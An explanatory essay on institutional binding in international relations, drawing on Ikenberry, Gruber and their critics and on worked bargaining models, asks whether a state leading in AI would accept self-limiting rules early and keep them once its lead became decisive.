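# Institutional binding: why leading states accept rules, and whether a prospective AI leader would

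## Leading states, international institutions and the question AI raises

Institutional binding is the practice of states joining institutions that limit how each member, including the strongest, may use its power. Weak states have an obvious reason to want such limits, but the strongest state's reasons for accepting them are less clear, since it can often get what it wants without them. Probably the best-known explanation comes from the political scientist G. John Ikenberry, who argued in *After Victory* (2000) that a state at the height of its power can gain by limiting itself, because other states will then accept its leadership and the rules will continue to benefit it after its power has faded.

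Ikenberry had in mind the settlements after great wars, above all the one the United States led after 1945. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same problem. One state may come to hold AI systems much more capable than anyone else's, and other states will want to know whether it would accept rules on how it uses them and keep to those rules later.

### Promises without an enforcer

Two firms that sign a contract inside one country do not need to trust each other much, because if one breaks it, the other can sue, and bailiffs and police can enforce the court's judgment. No world government exists to enforce agreements between states. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a common ruler and not disorder as such. The International Court of Justice in The Hague hears a case only where the states involved have in some form consented, and it has no police. In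 1986 it ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the ruling and, later that year, vetoed a United Nations resolution calling on it to comply.

States still keep most of their agreements, partly because the injured side can retaliate. If a country raises tariffs in breach of a trade deal, its partner can raise tariffs too. This works tolerably well between rough equals, but badly against a state so strong that it hardly feels the retaliation or can answer it with something worse. A strong state's promise is therefore harder to rely on. The government that makes it may be sincere, but the other side still has to ask what will hold that state to its word in ten years, under different leaders, once breaking the promise has become convenient.

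The weaker side wants a credible commitment, which is a promise that others expect the promiser to keep because breaking it would be impossible or would harm the promiser. For example, a deposit makes a tenant's promise to look after a flat credible. A landlord who knows nothing about the tenant's character can still rely on that promise, because the tenant would lose money by wrecking the flat. States have no obvious equivalent of the deposit, and much of the argument about binding concerns what might serve as one.

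Institutions are the main candidate. Ikenberry uses the word broadly, for the formal and informal organisations, rules, routines and practices within which political actors operate. A football league is an institution in this sense. It has a fixture list, a rulebook, referees and a disciplinary panel, and the richest club plays under the same offside rule as the poorest. A leading state, meaning the state with the most power in a given system or technology, is like the richest club. Ikenberry and many other scholars call a state that leads the whole international system a "hegemon". Britain was the leading state at sea for most of the nineteenth century, and the United States has led in most fields since 1945.

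Legitimacy is other states' acceptance that a leader's position, or a rule, is rightful. Football players may grumble when a referee calls a foul, but they usually stop, even though the referee could not force them to. This kind of acceptance is very useful to a leading state because a state that has it needs fewer threats and inducements. Ikenberry traces the point to the German sociologist Max Weber, who saw turning raw power into legitimate authority as the central dilemma of politics.

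Lock-in, finally, occurs when rules or standards persist because changing or leaving them is more burdensome than keeping them. Britain and most of continental Europe, for example, use different plugs, which inconveniences travellers, but neither is going to rewire every house to fix this. International rules can become similarly hard to change once governments, firms and officials have arranged their affairs around them. A leading state may therefore hope that rules it writes while strong will still be in place when it is weaker, which is also why other states should be careful about what they sign.

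The contrast between law at home and anarchy abroad is easy to exaggerate. Ikenberry thinks domestic and international politics differ in degree, since politics inside some countries is ruthless, while some parts of international politics run on consent and settled procedure. Kenneth Waltz, in the most influential account of the contrast, treated them as two different structures, one with a hierarchy and one without. Ikenberry measures the difference by how far institutions limit the "returns to power", meaning what a state or party gains by using a momentary advantage. A party that wins an election in a working democracy governs for a few years, under a constitution, and then faces the voters again. The losers can live with the result because they have not lost everything and may win next time. Where no such limits exist, a single defeat can be permanent, so there is much more reason to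 fight over every advantage.

### Dominate, abandon or build lasting rules

A state that wins a major war gains what Ikenberry calls a "windfall" of power. The old order has collapsed, its rivals are exhausted, and for a short time the basic rules are open to change. He counts five such moments in modern history, in 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945. He argues that the newly powerful state has three broad choices about how to use its power.

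A leading state can dominate, using its superior strength to win the continuing disputes over who gets what. The Soviet Union did this in Eastern Europe after 1945, when it kept its army there and made sure communist governments took power.

A leading state can withdraw and leave other countries to settle their own disputes. The United States came close to this after the First World War. President Woodrow Wilson had pressed for a League of Nations to keep the peace, but the Senate refused to approve the treaty that created it, and the United States never joined. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach in 1919, and he attributes the failure to Wilson's stubbornness, poor use of American power and conflicting interests among the allies.

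The leading state can instead build lasting rules, turning its favourable position into an order that other states support. This option requires other states' cooperation, and they have good reason to hold back. They fear that the leader will dominate them, or that it will draw them into an arrangement and then leave. To win them over, the leader has to practise strategic restraint, forgoing some immediate use of its power for longer-term gains, and make that restraint credible. In Ikenberry's account, leading states have relied on institutions for this purpose since 1815, most fully after 1945. He argues that Britain's effort in 1815 did not get very far because the other great powers were not democracies and could not make binding commitments. Russia's foreign policy, for example, depended heavily on Tsar Alexander himself.

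The three choices are a simplification. Ikenberry treats the settlement by rules as an ideal type that no real settlement has fully matched, and he grants that the United States after 1945 tried to lock other states in while leaving itself as free as possible. A state can also choose differently for different countries. The United States bound itself to Western Europe in 1949 and helped to overthrow the elected government of Guatemala in 1954. So the useful question about a leading state is usually how much restraint it accepted, towards whom and on which subjects.

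### The main institutions of the 1940s

Ikenberry writes that no great power had ever tried to institutionalise a postwar order so thoroughly as the United States did between 1944 and 1951. Besides a security treaty with Japan and other alliances in Asia, the results included these:

- The United Nations (UN), which dates from 1945, brings almost all states into one assembly and has a Security Council that can order sanctions or approve the use of force, unless one of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) casts a veto.
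- The International Monetary Fund (IMF), a product of the 1944 conference at Bretton Woods in New Hampshire, lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign bills, and until the early 1970s it also oversaw a system of fixed exchange rates.
- The World Bank came out of the same conference, lent at first for the rebuilding of Europe, and now lends mainly for development in poorer countries.
- The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries signed in 1947, committed its members to lower tariffs and to equal treatment of one another, and the World Trade Organization took over its rules in 1995.
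- The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is an alliance, formed in 1949, whose North American and European members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

Each of these institutions put some limit on the United States as well as on its partners, although the limits were not equal, as the Security Council veto shows. They also lasted. Many scholars expected NATO in particular to weaken after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Ikenberry takes its survival through the 1990s as evidence that the rules had come to bind states in their own right. However, he was writing in 2000, when the United States had no serious rival, so the years since then are a harder test of his theory.

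### The two AI questions

A prospective AI leader is a state that expects to have the most capable AI systems by a clear margin. In 2026 that usually means the United States, with China as the main rival. The lead could matter much as a military or economic lead does, because these systems can already write software, do scientific research and attack computer networks.

The first question is whether such a state is better off accepting rules early, before the margin of its lead is clear, than remaining unconstrained. The rules have to restrict the leader itself. Examples include outside inspection of its most powerful systems, limits on their military use, or a guarantee that allies will keep their access. A ban on selling advanced chips to a rival would not count, since it restricts only others.

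The second question is whether those rules would hold once the lead was decisive. A decisive capability gap is a lead so large that one state could impose its preferred outcomes and others could not punish it for doing so. The threat of retaliation, the ordinary reason for keeping an agreement, would then no longer restrain the leading state.

The answers depend on each other. If other states expect the leader to drop the rules as soon as it can, they will give little in return for its signature, and most of the gain from signing early disappears. But a government confident of winning the race may refuse to sign rules that would hold, because it could not get out later.

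Ikenberry's theory does not settle either question. He argues that a bigger gap in power makes the bargain easier to strike, since the leader can more easily give up short-term gains and weaker states have more to fear without an agreement. But the leading states he studied had just won a war and were at or near the peak of their relative strength. The lead in AI does not follow a war, the older institutions are still in place, and the lead may still be growing. Private companies also own the AI systems, so a government that promised restraint would have to impose it on domestic firms.

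As of early December 2026, American companies lead in AI, and most estimates put China between three and eight months behind. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places in the index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models. The best model scored 58 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 46. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary systems as of 3 December. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had earlier put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind. The lowest estimates come from Chinese sources. For example, a Tsinghua University dean put the gap at "two to three months" in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

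A lead of a few months does not look decisive when a rival is close enough to copy and respond. But the gap can be larger in particular skills than in general measures. When British and American government testers set an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, to attack a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. NDTV reported an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. More recently, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility of a nine-month gap, citing American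 export controls among the causes. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. The US government could conclude from these numbers that its lead is about to grow or about to vanish, and its interest in early rules would depend on which it believed.

The answers matter a great deal to middle powers, states with real capacity in AI such as the UK, Japan, Korea and Canada. None of them can equal American or Chinese capabilities alone, but together they can keep some technological independence, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Their hospitals, banks and armed forces will probably run at least partly on systems that foreign companies supply and a foreign government can cut off. If the leader has a motive to bind itself, middle powers can bargain now with their markets, their political support, Korea's memory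 chips and Britain's skill in testing models. They would also have reason to hurry, since all of these would be worth less to the leader as the gap widened. If the rules would not survive a decisive lead, middle powers might do better to spend the same effort on building their own computing capacity or pooling what they have.

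## Why a strong state might agree to limit itself

### The bargain step by step

Suppose a war has just ended and one of the winners is far stronger than everyone else. It can probably get its way on most questions this year. Over twenty years that becomes harder, because each new dispute needs another threat or payment, and the states that keep losing have reason to arm and look for allies. Ikenberry's *After Victory* begins from roughly this situation. The winner would like an order that other states support without constant pressure.

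Weaker states would like the leader's protection and access to its markets, but they fear both domination and abandonment. Those that fear domination want limits on what the leader may do, and perhaps a say in its decisions, while those that fear abandonment want commitments that are hard to reverse, such as troops stationed on their soil. If weaker states expect the leader's power to fade, they may prefer to wait for better terms, so the leader has to make signing now worth their while.

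*American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (Ikenberry, 2001) describes an exchange in which the leading state gives up some freedom to set its own policy and gets cooperation that it does not have to coerce. Other states accept its leadership and have less reason to form a coalition against it. Because they mostly comply willingly, the leader can spend less on monitoring and punishing them. The rules may also outlast the leader's strength and give it some benefits that it could no longer demand, which matters most to a leader that expects to decline.

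Ikenberry expects the rules to last because of increasing returns, the tendency of an arrangement to become more valuable to each user as more users adopt it. Exporters build factories because they expect foreign markets to stay open, and allied armies buy radios that work with one another's. Each decision makes leaving more expensive. Robert Keohane, the political scientist whose work Ikenberry builds on, had treated institutions mainly as sources of information and checks on cheating, which matter most once a leading state has declined. Ikenberry thinks institutions also matter at the start, because they help persuade weaker states to join.

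How tightly the leader is bound is less clear. In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), Ikenberry separates two versions of his earlier claim. In the strong version, the United States had tied itself to so many institutions and alliances that it could not break free. In the weak version, a president could try to break free but would not want to, and would face consequences for trying. Ikenberry drew this distinction after George W. Bush's administration had tried. The weak version is easier to defend, but it gives other governments much less reason to trust the leader's commitments.

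### What makes an order "constitutional"

Ikenberry sorts international orders into three types. In a balance of power, states check one another by arming and forming alliances. In a hegemonic order, the strongest state keeps order through rewards and threats. In a constitutional order, agreed rules limit how much the powerful gain from their power, as they do for parties in a working democracy. He uses "constitutional" by analogy, since some arrangements between states do a similar job to a written constitution, though the world has none.

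If the returns to power are high, a country that gains a temporary lead in steelmaking can use it to ruin its neighbour's industry, build a larger army with the proceeds and then dictate the border. If the returns are low, the country sells more steel and gets richer, but the neighbour keeps its border, its access to markets and its chance to catch up, so it has much less reason to resist the lead when it first appears. The historian Alex Roland, reviewing the book, quotes Ikenberry's formula that stable orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions".

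An order can be partly constitutional, or constitutional among only some states. Roland points out that Ikenberry describes two orders after 1945. One joined the United States to Western Europe and Japan, and its members handled disputes through rules and shared procedures. In the other, the United States contained the communist bloc with ordinary economic, political and military power. So a leading state can accept rules with its partners while competing with its main rival largely outside them.

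### The size of the gap and the type of state

Ikenberry argues that two conditions make a binding settlement more likely. One is a large gap in power between the leading state and the others. He expects more binding as the gap widens.

Many people would guess the opposite, since a state that hardly needs the others has little reason to offer them anything. If Ikenberry's prediction holds for AI, a wide American lead should make it easier to agree on rules that limit the United States. If the more common guess is right, such rules become less likely as the lead grows.

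His reasoning is stronger on why weaker states would sign than on why the leader would want a deal. A larger gap gives weaker states more incentive to sign and the leader more capacity to make the deal, but it does not necessarily make the leader want one more. The United States was wealthy in 1945, but it badly wanted a prosperous Western Europe outside Soviet control, and it could not get this without the Europeans. The cases he argues from do not include a gap wide enough to remove the leader's need for other states.

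The other condition is that the parties are democracies. Ikenberry thinks institutions between democracies are "stickier", partly because outsiders can see and sometimes influence how an open government makes decisions.

### What happened in 1815, 1919 and 1945

States limited the power of the strongest long before they used institutions to do it. In the settlements of 1648 and 1713, they mainly divided territory and set rival powers against one another. Ikenberry focuses on the next three settlements, in which he finds increasingly ambitious attempts to tie the great powers together.

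Britain came out of the wars against Napoleon in 1815 as the leading naval and financial power. It offered restraint and handed back many of the French and Dutch colonies it had captured. In return, the great powers agreed to manage their disputes through regular consultation, an arrangement known as the Concert of Europe. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Ikenberry cites, says that statesmen of the time came to think they could best contain a menacing state by keeping it close. A more ambitious plan, a general guarantee of security, failed because the partners could not commit to it, and Ikenberry counts 1815 as only a partial case of institutional binding.

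In 1919 the United States had the stronger position, and most of the western victors were democracies. Woodrow Wilson offered a League of Nations in which members would protect one another. British and French leaders wanted a more concrete American commitment to the security of Western Europe. Wilson thought that democracy was spreading across Europe and that a community of democracies could largely govern itself, so the United States would not have to police it. To his allies, he seemed to be lecturing them on reform while being unwilling to promise troops. He did sign a separate treaty to help France against a German attack, but the Senate never voted on it, so France did not get the guarantee it had bargained for. The United States also got little of the order it had asked for.

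The 1945 settlement is Ikenberry's strongest example. The United States offered its allies military protection and access to its market, technology and supplies. In return, they gave it diplomatic, economic and logistical support, and most later held dollars even when American policy was inflationary. Germany was the hardest part. France would accept West German rearmament only inside a larger alliance, which required a lasting American commitment to Europe. The integrated NATO force constrained German power, reassured France and made it harder for the United States to leave.

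American officials also made concessions on trade. The State Department had wanted a system of largely free trade that needed little American supervision. Britain and the continental governments feared a postwar depression and wanted more regulation and more protection for weak economies. The United States pressed them hard but, according to Ikenberry, eventually moved far from its original proposals because it preferred agreement to deadlock. American pressure also sometimes failed. The 1946 loan to Britain required the British to let holders of sterling exchange it freely for dollars. When Britain did so in July 1947, its reserves drained so fast that it suspended convertibility after about five weeks.

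These three cases support the argument less firmly than their neat progression suggests. The gap in power was largest in 1945, when the partners were also mostly democracies, so the effects of the two conditions are hard to separate. The Soviet threat is a third possible cause. Ikenberry admits that the Cold War makes the role of institutions difficult to judge, which is why he puts so much weight on the survival of the alliances after 1991. He attributes the successes to conditions but blames Wilson for the main failure, in 1919. He may well be right about Wilson, but explaining the cases in this way makes the theory hard to test.

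### When the leader can go ahead alone

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* (2000) that other states may join an institution because the leader will build it anyway and staying out would be worse than joining. He calls this advantage "go-it-alone power". A state that has it does not need to limit itself to get others to join.

Gruber's main European example in *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (1999) is the European Monetary System (EMS), which from 1979 tied participating currencies to one another within narrow bands. In his account, France and Germany expected to gain from the system and could have run it by themselves. Italy and Britain would have preferred to keep floating exchange rates. But once their neighbours were ready to go ahead, they could no longer keep the old arrangement and had to choose between joining a system they disliked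 and being left outside it.

Some made-up numbers show how this works. Zero stands for how well off each side was under the old arrangement.

| Outcome | France and Germany | Britain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old floating exchange rates | 0 | 0 |
| New system without Britain | +2 | −3 |
| New system with Britain | +3 | −1 |

Britain joins voluntarily and without being threatened, because −1 is better than −3, but it ends up worse off than before. France and Germany gain one extra point from British membership, so they might make small concessions to get it, but they don't have to. Now suppose the new system is worthless to them without Britain, so their +2 becomes 0. If they cannot credibly start it alone, Britain can hold out for terms that leave it better off than it was under the old arrangement. Ikenberry's bargain fits this second case, in which the strong side needs the weak side's consent.

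Gruber (1999), in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, applies the same reasoning to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico. He argues that the Mexican and Canadian governments intensely disliked the arrangement but joined it without being bullied. The order of events makes this plausible for Canada. It had signed its own free trade agreement with the United States in 1988, and when Mexico asked for one in 1990, Canada risked losing its privileged access if it stayed out of the talks. The argument is less obvious for Mexico, since its government made the request. Gruber must be arguing that the 1988 agreement had already made Mexico's situation worse, and that Mexico was responding to this.

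In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance credits Gruber with an insight into why states join international institutions, but rejects his explanation of why these institutions have multiplied and why states so rarely form coalitions against the strongest state.

### Telling the two accounts apart

A state might sign an agreement willingly on either Ikenberry's account or Gruber's. On Ikenberry's, it should prefer the new arrangement to the old one, while on Gruber's, some members should wish that nobody had ever proposed the new one. Governments usually welcome an agreement they have just signed, whatever their ministers think of it, so cabinet papers and private negotiating records are better evidence than public statements. They may show whether a state would have gone back to the old arrangement if it could.

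The leader's concessions are also informative, provided it gave up something it valued to states whose cooperation it did not need. The American retreat on postwar trade supports Ikenberry's account. The British loan supports it less well, since Britain accepted the currency condition only because it desperately needed dollars. The loan is not a clean example of Gruber's mechanism either, because the United States was attaching conditions to help, which is more direct than removing an old arrangement.

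What the leader could have built alone also matters. Two countries can run a free trade area without a third, but the United States could not have organised the defence of Western Europe without Western Europeans. Many of them wanted that defence, and the historian Geir Lundestad called the result an "empire by invitation". A colleague quoted by Ikenberry recalled that when the American secretary of state, George Marshall, announced aid for Europe in 1947, the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, was relieved above all that the Americans were not going home again.

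This is evidence against the view that NATO's weaker members secretly regretted the arrangement. But it also complicates Ikenberry's account. He says that many states saw abandonment as a greater risk than domination, partly because an ocean separated them from the United States. If so, the Europeans wanted American involvement most, and they may have asked for little restraint in exchange. Both a commitment to stay and a limit on the use of power are forms of binding, but a leader can commit to stay without limiting its power much.

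The accounts differ most on how a leader should behave as its lead over other states grows. Ikenberry expects it to bind itself more. Gruber's logic implies that its terms should get harsher, because a bigger lead usually makes it easier for the leader to proceed alone and more painful for others to stay out. Researchers could test this by following one leader in one field as its lead widened and checking whether its offers became more generous. The three postwar settlements don't allow that comparison because they involve different leaders in different centuries.

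Members' later behaviour is another way to check why they joined. Those who value the rules should help to maintain them when the leader weakens, while those who joined only to avoid exclusion should try to reopen the terms once exclusion hurts less. Currency speculators drove Britain and Italy out of the EMS's exchange-rate mechanism in September 1992, so their exit does little to support Gruber. Italy rejoined in 1996. Gruber (2005), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, notes how flexible many newer institutions are and asks whether unequal power and the prospect of a change of government at home help to explain it. The flexibility that makes rules easier for a reluctant state to accept also makes them easier for a strong state to loosen.

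Both accounts can be true of the same institution. France and Germany may have wanted a bargain with each other, while Italy and Britain followed because they feared exclusion. A leader might likewise offer real restraint to the few partners it needs and give everyone else terms they can only accept or reject.

### What historians dispute

Historians have complained about Ikenberry's use of history. Roberts (2001), in *Pushing Restraint*, thinks the term "leading state" hides too much, because a state can lead in one respect and not in another. The United States began to dissolve its army almost as soon as the fighting stopped in 1918, before the peace talks had properly begun, so its actual power in 1919 was smaller than its economy suggests. In 1945 it had no way to counter the Red Army's physical control of Eastern Europe. These facts matter for the first condition, because a measure of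 the gap that leaves out troops on the ground may misjudge what each state could impose on the others.

Roberts also objects to Ikenberry's choice of cases. The great powers met in Paris in 1856, after the Crimean War, and in Berlin in 1878, after a war between Russia and the Ottoman Empire. For about half a century, he says, the Concert of Europe managed the Ottoman decline without a major war. Ikenberry could fairly reply that he is explaining only settlements after the largest wars. Still, the Concert worked for decades among mostly undemocratic powers, with no single state dictating terms, which suggests that neither of his conditions is strictly necessary for useful restraint. On democracy, Roberts recalls that nineteenth-century European statesmen despaired of British parliamentary governments because those governments could not commit their successors.

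Another complaint is that the standard story makes American decisions in the 1940s look too deliberate. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy magazine, cautions against the idea that world orders come from a long-term master plan. Ikenberry largely agrees. He describes UN enthusiasts, free traders and military strategists each building their own piece of the postwar order, with a bargain that was mostly implicit. This account is probably more accurate, but it weakens the evidence about motive. If different offices created the limits on American power for their own reasons, those limits do not show that the United States weighed self-restraint and chose it.

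The sharpest dispute is over consent. In a 2018 analysis published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, Patrick Porter argues that the United States did not bind itself by the system's rules and often broke them to shape the system. His examples include the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba by exiles whom the United States had armed. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, similarly doubts that binding institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power. Ikenberry can partly answer this, because he claims restraint mainly among the industrial democracies, and Cuba was not one of them. But consent had limits among those democracies too. Ikenberry himself recounts in a footnote that in the 1950s, when people speculated that a future West German government might ask American troops to leave, an Eisenhower official joked that the United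 States would respond by doubling them.

Trachtenberg (2025) raises a newer objection in *The Rules-Based International Order*. According to India's World's summary of the article, he argues that scholars have reversed cause and effect in explaining the long peace. The great powers first reached political settlements by accommodating one another's interests, and the institutions followed from those settlements. The institutions may still have reassured allies and made agreements easier to run. But if he is right, keeping the peace depends mainly on a leading state reaching some accommodation with its strongest rival, which signing rules with its friends does not achieve.

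## When signing early pays, for a declining leader and for a rising one

### A lead that will not last

A footballer of thirty-one may prefer a four-year contract to a better-paid one-year deal because he expects to be slower in four years. A nineteen-year-old who expects to improve would rather sign for a year and negotiate again. Ikenberry's leading state is in the older player's position. He writes that it enters the postwar period "sitting on a declining power base", a line that the political scientist Henry Nau highlighted in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters by Jervis, Nau and Schweller.

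American history fits this in hindsight. The United States produced more than 45 per cent of world output just after the Second World War and 26 per cent in 2023, according to Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas's *Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (2025). But decline could have been a motive for binding only if American officials expected it. They could easily have foreseen some of it, since Europe and Japan were in ruins and would presumably recover. An official who wanted a prosperous Western Europe was in effect planning for a smaller American share.

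A state can also be pulling ahead of some countries while others catch up with it. In *Power and liberal order* (2005), Ikenberry notes that the United States had grown faster than Europe and Japan in the decade after the Cold War. But China and India were rising, so he thought it still had reason to build institutions for a time "after unipolarity", when it would no longer be the only superpower. A government that compared itself mainly with its allies would have felt less urgency to do this.

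Ikenberry's reasoning seems to imply that a rising leader, a state that expects its lead to grow, should wait to sign. The American secretary of state John Foster Dulles argued along these lines in a June 1955 memo, quoted in Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that American military potential gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". The Soviet economy did eventually fail, but some thirty-five years later, long after the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons.

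### A worked example

Some made-up numbers help show what expected decline does and doesn't explain. Suppose a leading state and a weaker side divide 100 points in each of two periods. Without an institution, each side gets points equal to its power, minus 10 that it loses in coercing the other or resisting coercion. A leader with power of 70 gets 60, and the weaker side, with power of 30, gets 20. With an institution, neither side loses those 10 points. The leader gets a fixed share, *s*, in both periods, and the weaker side gets the rest. Both sides value a point in the second period at 0.9 of a point in the first.

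Suppose a leader's power falls from 70 to 50. Without an institution, it gets 60 and then 40, which is worth 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 96 today. With an institution, it gets *s* in both periods, which is worth 1.9*s*, so it signs if *s* is at least 96 ÷ 1.9, or about 50.5. The weaker side would get 20 and then 40 without an institution, which is worth 56. It signs if its own share is at least 29.5, so *s* can be at most 70.5. Any *s* between 50.5 and 70.5 leaves both sides better off.

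The same arithmetic gives a range for a leader whose power rises from 50 to 80, and for one whose power rises from 50 to 99, which represents a decisive capability gap. When power rises to 99, each side loses only 1 point to coercion in the second period instead of 10, because a state so far ahead hardly has to fight to get its way.

| Leader | Power in each period | Shares both sides would accept | Leader's second-period payoff if it leaves | What it gains by leaving |
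|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Declining | 70, then 50 | 50.5 to 70.5 | 40 | Nothing |
| Rising | 50, then 80 | 54.2 to 74.2 | 70 | 10, if *s* is 60 |
| Rising to a decisive gap | 50, then 99 | 67.5 to 78.9 | 98 | 28, if *s* is 70 |

Every row contains a mutually acceptable bargain, so one is possible whether or not the leader expects to decline. The range of acceptable bargains is 20 points wide for both the declining leader and the one that rises to 80, because the two sides together save 20 points in each period by not coercing each other. The rising leader asks for somewhat more, but it can also gain from signing. With the decisive gap, the range shrinks to about 11.5 points, because coercion then takes few resources in the second period and avoiding it saves little.

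The larger difference appears after signing. By the second period, the declining leader would get only 40 by leaving, less than any share it would have accepted, so it stays. The weaker side might leave, because it too could get 40 by then, and any *s* above 60 gives it less than that. A declining leader that wants its rules to last should therefore settle for a share below 60, although it could take 60 by force in the first period. This is strategic restraint in Ikenberry's sense, and it benefits the leader here.

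The leader that rises to 80 could get 70 in the second period by acting without the institution (its outside option). If *s* is 60, it gains 10 points by leaving. If *s* is above 70, it has no reason to leave, and the weaker side would still accept anything up to 74.2. So a lasting bargain is possible even without a penalty for exit. But the weaker side would have to hand over more than 70 per cent from the start, when the other state is no stronger than it is, and few parliaments seem likely to approve that.

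If *s* is between 60 and 70, the weaker side should expect the leader to leave the agreement, and it would then get 10 points in the second period. It would also get less than 40 in the first period, when it could have had 40 without signing. It should refuse to sign unless the leader would face a large enough penalty for leaving. At a share of 65, for example, the penalty would have to be at least 5 points.

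With the decisive gap, the leader gains about 19 points by leaving even with a share of 78.9, the most the weaker side would accept. To deter it, leaving would have to bring a loss at least that large, and the threat of retaliation probably would not be enough. Fearon describes a similar problem in civil wars, where a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal may eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently, leaving nobody able to punish it.

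One way to avoid this is to let the leader's share rise with its power. If it got 50 points in the first period and 98.5 in the second, it would have no reason to leave. Such rules can last a long time, but they don't bind anyone because they simply follow power. The weaker side would end up with 1.5 points, slightly better than the nothing it would get otherwise.

### Whether weaker states should wait or hurry

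Suppose the leader is declining, and the two sides go without an institution in the first period, then sign one in the second and split the savings equally. Their power is equal by then, so the weaker side gets 50. It gets only 20 in the first period, so waiting is worth 20 + 0.9 × 50 = 65 to it today. Signing at once is worth more than that as long as the leader asks for less than about 65.8. The chance to wait therefore improves the weaker side's terms, but it is a reason to refuse only if the leader asks for more than that.

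If the leader's power is rising to 80, the same delay leaves the weaker side with 20. Signing today, at a share in the middle of the range both sides would accept, would give it nearly 36 in each period. The weaker side should therefore hurry to sign, provided that the agreement will hold. If it expects the leader to leave the agreement, signing early gets it only one period of good treatment, and it should not concede as much as it would for two.

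How much a rising state needs other states also varies by subject. Kastner, Pearson and Rector use this to explain why China has supported some international regimes, contributed little to others and even threatened to undermine some to improve its position. They argue that an emerging power invests more in a regime when its outside options are poor, and relies on other states' efforts when those options are good. Weaker states might therefore do better to ask a rising leader for rules on subjects where it still needs their cooperation, even if other subjects worry them more.

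Timing can affect who gets into an agreement as well as its terms. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, modelled a leading state that decides how much effort to demand from others, knowing that some will stay out if it demands too much. In their model, a very large leader forms a small group whose members contribute a lot, and it builds institutions that speed up the discovery and punishment of violations. A smaller leader gathers more states and asks less of each. A country that a dominant leader would leave out may therefore be included once that leader has weakened, though in a shallower agreement.

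A leader that expects to weaken has a motive to build institutions, but Stone and colleagues find that a leader is more inclined to build them while it is still large. Both can be true if the leader acts at its peak because it foresees its decline. A leader that waits until the decline is obvious may have the motive but get only shallow commitments.

### Not knowing who will lead

So far both sides have known whose power would grow. Now suppose they have equal power today, and each has an even chance of ending up with 80 in the second period while the other has 20. Without an institution, the winner would get 70 and the loser 10. Either side might prefer a guaranteed 50, for the same reason that people insure their houses, and neither yet knows which of them the rule will restrain.

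Once they find out, however, the winner could gain 20 points by leaving. Its choice depends on how long it expects to stay ahead. Suppose there is one more period, and that leaving ends the rules for good. If the winner keeps its lead, it gains another 20. If it loses the lead, it gets 10 instead of 50. With the future still weighted at 0.9, staying is the better choice only if the winner thinks it has a more than 70 per cent chance of losing the lead, and a government would have to be quite pessimistic about its own prospects to think that.

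Carvalho and colleagues developed a much fuller version of this for world trade. In their model, the largest economy chooses in each period between trade rules and bargaining by power. Creating rules is expensive for the leader, but dropping them costs nothing. A "dominant" leader gains in the short run from bargaining by power. A "hegemon" prefers rules because it is so strong that, without them, smaller countries would rather stay away than deal with it.

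In this model, only a hegemon creates rules. But a dominant leader may keep rules it inherits, because it expects to be one of the weaker countries some day and does not want a rival to be unconstrained then. This requires that governments be patient, that the dominant country change often, and that rules be fairly hard to create. If rules were easy to create, a leader could drop them and count on a later hegemon to restore them.

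In a simulation with two countries by Carvalho and colleagues, lasting rules depended heavily on frequent turnover in which country was dominant. When they raised the chance that a dominant country stays dominant from one period to the next from 10 per cent to 99 per cent, lasting rules virtually disappeared, even for very patient governments. A government that believes an early lead in AI would reinforce itself expects little turnover, so it has little use for rules as insurance.

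Their model also allows a dominant leader to prolong its lead by bargaining through power. In their simulations, this option makes surprisingly little difference to whether the rules survive, even when choosing power removes all risk of losing the lead. One reason is that a dominant country expects to become a hegemon eventually, and would then have to spend resources restoring any rules it had dropped. It would not expect to restore them if smaller countries had no way of staying out, because a hegemon could then exploit those countries without driving them away. Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that without a hegemon's preference for rules, no leader in their model has a reason to create them. Their result is therefore reassuring about a leader that still needs willing partners, but much less so about one with a decisive lead in capability.

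### Elections and arguments over lasting terms

A weight of 0.9 on the second period is high for a government that may lose office next year. Suppose both sides weight it at 0.3 instead. The declining leader now wants a share of at least 55.4, up from 50.5, because most of the benefit of signing comes in the second period, which it now values less. The rising leader will accept as little as 46.9, down from 54.2. A rising leader with a short-sighted government is therefore easier to sign up. But short-sightedness does nothing to keep that leader in the agreement, and the officials who decide whether to leave may belong to a party that opposed the agreement from the start.

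Fearon's main point is that patience, which makes a deal easier to enforce, can also delay agreement on one. States have to agree on one of several possible deals before they can enforce any of them. In his model, each of two states prefers a different deal and holds out in the hope that the other will give in. If they expect the agreement to last, getting its preferred deal is worth more to each state, so each has more reason to hold out.

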